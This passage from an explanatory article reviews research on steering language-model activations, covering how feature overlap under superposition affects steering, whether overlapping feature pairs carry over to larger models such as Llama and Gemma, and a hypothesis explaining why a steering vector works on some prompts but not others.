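However, we can't infer much about ordinary steering from the size of these effects. Gong and colleagues searched for a suitable steering strength between −20 and 20 for each edit, so they measured how far an overlapping feature can push the target rather than how far it usually does. Effects were also much weaker in GPT-2-small than in Pythia. Gemma-2-2B is deeper than either but fell between them on the main measure, so depth alone can't explain the difference.

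A second type of steering vector used gradients, computed from the words that most activate each feature, instead of decoder vectors. The effects were about ten times as large but hardly depended on overlap, and the target feature's own gradient worked less well than those of unrelated features. Overlap between SAE directions was therefore not the main reason these vectors were effective.

Crowding also mattered for single neurons. Amplifying neurons with strong connections to many features changed the output more than amplifying neurons with few. Amplifying neurons connected to more than 500 groups of features had a very large effect, but switching them off had less effect than switching off less connected neurons. Amplifying such a neuron could therefore do more damage than switching it off.

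### Does the same interference occur in other models?

Gong and colleagues found many pairs of unrelated features that overlap in both Pythia and GPT-2-small. One such pair is locations and data types in programming languages. These shared pairs suggest that the overlap is not an accident of training, because accidental overlap should produce different pairs in each model.

They then tested whether these pairs carry over to larger models. They placed snippets that strongly activate the overlapping features before a prompt and counted how often words of the target type rose into the 30 most likely next words. The table shows the success rate in percent for text from features with high overlap in the small models, text from features with lower overlap, and random text.

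| Target | Model | High overlap | Lower overlap | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| Locations | Gemma-2-9B | 12.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Locations | Llama-3.1-70B | 28.2 | 23.1 | 24.5 |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 32.9 | 30.6 |
| Numbers | Gemma-2-9B | 29.9 | 30.6 | 27.2 |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-70B | 8.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Science | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 | 19.0 | 17.9 |
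| Science | Gemma-2-9B | 20.4 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| Science | Llama-3.1-70B | 48.2 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

Text from high-overlap features did better than random text in all nine rows, but usually by only one to four points. For numbers, text from lower-overlap features worked slightly better in two of the three models. For several other types of target, the team found no clear transfer. Even in GPT-2-small, the source of some of the pairs, high-overlap text did worse than random text at promoting numbers (30.3% versus 34.7%).

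This test changes the prompt, not the activations, so it is only indirect evidence about steering. The team also steered the two smaller instruction-tuned models with gradient vectors. For locations, names and emotions, this increased the presence of target words among the ten most likely words, with a success rate above 95%. However, the team tuned the steering strength for this, and the gradient vectors had already depended little on overlap.

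The shared pairs may be more related than they look. Gong and colleagues had two language models check 459,229 of them for less obvious connections, such as occurring in the same situation. At least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of the pairs. In a stricter test, a judge compared a high-overlap pair with a low-overlap pair whose descriptions were equally similar, and picked the high-overlap pair as more related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

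Overlap therefore seems to partly reflect patterns in the training text, as in small networks that place correlated features close together. This makes interference harder to distinguish from dependence. If a model has learned that two things tend to occur together, increasing one feature when the other is active may help it predict ordinary text and be a side effect only when someone steers.

### Overlap and the quality of the steering vector

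Interference might also make steering vectors less accurate by mixing other features into the direction when it is estimated. But in Bhattarai and Alhanai's tests on artificial activations, the largest overlap between features was almost unrelated to how well the two groups of examples separated, and good separation was associated with an accurate vector.

The number of other features active at once mattered somewhat more (its correlation with separation was −0.33). This fits the way the artificial data work. Each steering vector comes from 400 pairs of examples, and the other features are equally active in both groups on average, so they mostly cancel in the difference but leave some random noise. By a rough calculation, this noise has a length of about 1 with 20 other features active and about 2.5 with 120. The true difference between the groups has a length of only 0.2 to 1.8, so the noise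 can easily be larger.

The same design explains why overlap hardly mattered. Other features differ between the two groups only by chance, so even one that lies close to the target does not systematically enter the vector. Real examples often lack this balance. For instance, the formal texts may also be longer than the informal ones.

The study supports the view that much unreliable steering comes from poorly estimated vectors, but it doesn't show that overlap is harmless. The overlaps in these tests went up to 0.24. At that level, steering with even a perfect vector would change a neighboring feature's reading by 24% as much as the target's. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not steer the artificial features, so they could not have observed this side effect.

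### Why steering works on one input and fails on another

Gao and colleagues, who also showed how much steering each token position can withstand, use overlap to explain a different problem: the same vector can work well on one prompt and fail on another. Their cylindrical representation hypothesis explains this by comparing the steering vector with the ideal edit for each prompt.

The ideal edit, which moves the current activation to one that produces a fluent answer with the desired concept, can be pictured as the axis of a cylinder. It usually changes several concepts whose directions overlap, but the components of those changes perpendicular to the axis cancel out.

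An ordinary steering vector is an average over many examples, so for any particular prompt it points partly off the axis. According to the hypothesis, some off-axis directions strengthen the target concept and others strengthen its competitors, so two vectors at the same angle to the axis can have different effects.

Superposition can make it hard to predict which directions will help. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same ideal edit. In the earlier triangle of three directions, for example, adding feature 1 gives the same vector as subtracting features 2 and 3. Gao and colleagues prove that knowing both the ideal edit and the steering vector isn't enough to reliably predict whether the sideways part will help.

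They tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, they gradually removed the sideways part of the steering vector. The concept then needed a higher steering strength to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. The sideways part thus contributes to both the effect and the damage, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining vector does less damage for the same effect. The method also isn't practical, because it requires knowing the ideal edit for each prompt in advance.

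Another experiment tested whether prompts with similar ideal edits need similar steering strengths. It found no meaningful relationship (a correlation of −0.034). This result is consistent with the theorem, but also with any other cause of variation in the needed strength, including measurement noise.

The theorem is also narrower than it may seem. A model computes its answer from its activations, so if two prompts produced identical activations throughout the steered layer, the same vector would change the model's predictions identically, whatever mixture of concepts a researcher saw in them. When the vector affects prompts with the same ideal edit differently, the cause must be their starting activations, which the ideal edit leaves out. In the triangle, for instance, whether adding feature 1 meaningfully weakens feature 2 depends on whether feature 2 was already active.

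Superposition therefore limits how well the ideal edit alone predicts the outcome, but it doesn't make the outcome random. A method that also used the starting activation might predict the outcome better. Gao and colleagues' experiments measured whether the target concept appeared and whether the text stayed coherent, so they don't show whether the same approach would predict changes in other concepts.
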